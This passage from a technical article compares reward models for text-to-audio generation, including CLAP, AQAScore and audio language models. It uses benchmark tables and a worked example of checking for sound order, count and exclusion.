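| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Five LAION-CLAP checkpoints | 14.8 to 21.5 | 4.5 to 9.3 | 1.8 to 4.5 | 31.0 to 37.1 | 5.6 to 17.3 | 4.1 to 11.2 |
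| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.0 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| AQAScore, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
| AQAScore, Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 18.9 |
| AQAScore, Audio Flamingo 3 Chat | 24.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

On order, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 67.0% when it chooses the caption but 52.0% when it chooses the recording, which is the comparison a reward has to make. On binding, it scores only 37.1% when it chooses the recording, so at most about 69% of its individual choices can be right. It is well ahead of CompA-CLAP on binding but would still fail a 75% pass mark. On order, the limit is about 76% if every item has two recordings, so the model could pass only narrowly.

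The Chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 does much worse than the base version. *AQAScore* suggests that tuning a model for conversation may distort its probabilities. Developers should therefore test the exact version they plan to use. Question wording had a fairly small effect across the templates the paper compared, but the default template asks about the events without explicitly asking about their order.

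### One question for each requirement

Kuan and colleagues score order separately from presence. They use an audio language model to detect which required sounds are present and the order in which they occur. The presence score is the share of required sounds detected. The order score is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If one of the three pairs in a three-sound clip is reversed, the order score is 0.33.

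Qwen2.5-Omni-7B found all the sounds in only 72.4% of CompA recordings. When it found them all, it got their order right 89.3% of the time, so it did both in 64.7% of the recordings. On spliced clips, its accuracy on order fell from 99.7% with two sounds to 81.2% with four.

These figures could be too high if the question lists the sounds in the order they occur, because a model could then succeed by repeating the list. Among clips generated by AudioLDM2 that contained both requested sounds, the same model found the requested order in only 55.7%, so it evidently doesn't always repeat the list. A developer can rule out this shortcut by asking each question twice, once with the sounds listed in each order.

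Kuan and colleagues then trained TangoFlux with DPO on pairs labelled in different ways. For the language-model labels, a winner had to contain every sound in the right order, while a loser was missing a sound or had the sounds in the wrong order. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to label the pairs and the 7B version to evaluate the results. The table shows the percentages for prompts with three sounds.

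| | Before training | CLAP labels | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sounds present | 48.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 |
| Right order, if all are present | 67.9 | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Both | 32.8 | 37.3 | 55.0 |

CLAP labels helped with missing sounds but hardly changed event order, as expected from a score that is insensitive to order. The language-model labels improved both. Human ratings provide some independent support. Three listeners rated the relevance of 50 generated samples at an average of 3.39 out of 5 before training, 3.55 with CLAP labels and 4.28 with language-model labels.

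Splitting the task into questions also worked better than having the language model describe each clip and comparing its description with the prompt. When pairs were ranked using descriptions, the generator produced all three sounds in the right order for only 37.9% of the prompts. A short description can easily omit a sound or leave the order unclear.

### Evidence against trusting the answers

Earlier tests of audio language models gave much worse results. In 2024, Kuan and Lee asked models the same question about two CompA recordings with sounds in opposite orders, such as whether a dog barks before a car horn sounds. The right answer is "yes" for one recording and "no" for the other. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got both right only 19.9% of the time. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" 99.4% of the time and got both right in 0.4% of pairs.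 Asking the models to describe the recording first helped most of them, but none reached 25%. On matching sounds to sources, the best result without describing the recording first was 18.6%.

AQAScore's 52.0% on order comes from the same collection of recordings, but the improvement is partly due to comparing probabilities instead of written answers, not just to newer models. A model that always writes "yes" can give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for the right recording and 0.95 for the wrong one. AQAScore would then rank them correctly, while the 2024 test would count one answer as wrong. A developer who uses yes/no answers as pass marks, as in the previous method, needs to check for a bias toward "yes".

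*Audio Entailment* (Deshmukh, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested logical inference by asking models whether a recording shows a statement to be true, shows it to be false or leaves it open. A recording of someone flipping through a book, for example, leaves open whether they are organising documents. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. On Clotho recordings, the best audio language model was right 54.4% of the time, little better than MS-CLAP 2023 at 51.6%. On AudioCaps, LAION-CLAP did better than the best audio language model, with 58.7% against 56.2%.

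Statements that the recording neither confirmed nor ruled out were especially difficult. SALMONN, one of the stronger language models overall, recognised only about 7% of them. A reward with this weakness could give credit for any plausible detail in the prompt, even if the generator didn't produce it. Describing the audio first raised Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy from 54.4% to 60.8%.

Newer models do well on a simpler version of the problem. *AQAScore* includes a test in which a model must choose between a true caption and one with a noun changed to something that isn't in the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right at least 98% of the time, while the best CLAP checkpoint reached 91.8% on AudioCaps and 82.2% on Clotho. The test doesn't cover statements that the recording neither confirms nor rules out.

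Models can still rely too much on the prompt. Lin and colleagues describe a clip of a steady drone, generated from a prompt about a motor that speeds up, cuts out and stops. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B repeated the prompt's account of the motor and rated the match 4.5 out of 5, while people gave it 2.1. It also gave 4.5 to a clip of continuous chirping, although the prompt asked for a single chirp first. On the RELATE test set, the ratings it gave after writing out its reasoning correlated at only 0.063 with human ratings.

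Training can correct much of this. Lin and colleagues trained the same model on 10,362 clips with human ratings and on explanations written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its correlation on RELATE rose to 0.594, compared with 0.437 for CLAP. On PAM, which wasn't in the training data, it reached 0.657, compared with 0.493. The improved model rated both clips 1.8, but two examples are too few to show how well it handles order or counts in general.

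### Cost per clip

CLAP encodes a recording once and can then compare it with any number of short texts with little extra computation. AQAScore runs a model with billions of parameters, but Li and colleagues consider it efficient because the model produces only one token. The open models in the *AQAScore* experiments ran on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Asking each question separately multiplies the number of runs. TangoFlux's original training used 20,000 prompts per round with five clips each, so asking five questions about each clip would take 500,000 runs per round. A developer can reduce this number by first using CLAP to discard clips that are obviously missing a sound.

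Written reasoning takes more compute because the model may produce hundreds of tokens for each clip. *AQAScore* allowed up to 512 in its comparisons. Commercial models also carry a fee for every request, and Lin and colleagues consider Gemini 3.1 Pro impractical for large-scale evaluation, partly because of such fees.

### One prompt from start to finish

The prompt "a dog barks twice, then a car passes, with no speech" has two required sounds, a count, an order and an exclusion. The developer starts with a recording that matches the prompt and makes four altered versions.

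| Altered recording | What it tests | Prompt that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Two barks, then a train | Required sounds | "a dog barks twice, then a train passes, with no speech" |
| Three barks, then a car | Count | "a dog barks three times, then a car passes, with no speech" |
| A car, then two barks | Order | "a car passes, then a dog barks twice, with no speech" |
| Two barks, then a car, with someone talking | Exclusion | "a dog barks twice, then a car passes, with speech" |

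For each row, the reward should score the original recording higher on the original prompt and the altered recording higher on the other prompt. About 200 sets with different dogs, vehicles and voices would give a usable estimate. The evidence so far suggests that CLAP would pass the first row and fail on order and exclusion. Its result on the count is hard to predict.

The developer could then combine several checks. They could ask an audio language model "Is a dog barking?" and "Is a car passing?" and, if both sounds are present, "Does the dog bark before the car passes?" To check that no one speaks, they could ask "Is anyone speaking?" and use one minus the probability of "Yes" in the reward. This avoids a negated question, which changed the answers of many models in Kuan and Lee's tests. An event detector could count the barks, since audio language models did poorly in the counting benchmark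 described earlier.

The way these scores are combined matters too. Here are two clips with invented scores:

| Clip | Dog | Car | Order | Two barks | No speech | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but slightly noisy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Very clear, but with speech | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The average slightly favours the clip that breaks the prompt, while the lowest score clearly favours the correct one. For preference pairs, the developer can require the winner to pass every check and the loser to fail at least one. If only one clip in ten passes every check, a group of five contains a winner 41% of the time and a group of 24 contains one 92% of the time. A prompt with this many requirements therefore needs more clips than a simple one.

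The last step is to have people label the generator's own clips for each of the five requirements. If the detector can't count the generator's barks reliably, the developer can leave the count out of the reward and keep "twice" in the generator's prompt. People should then count the barks in clips from before and after training, because the generator could get worse at producing the right number without losing any reward.
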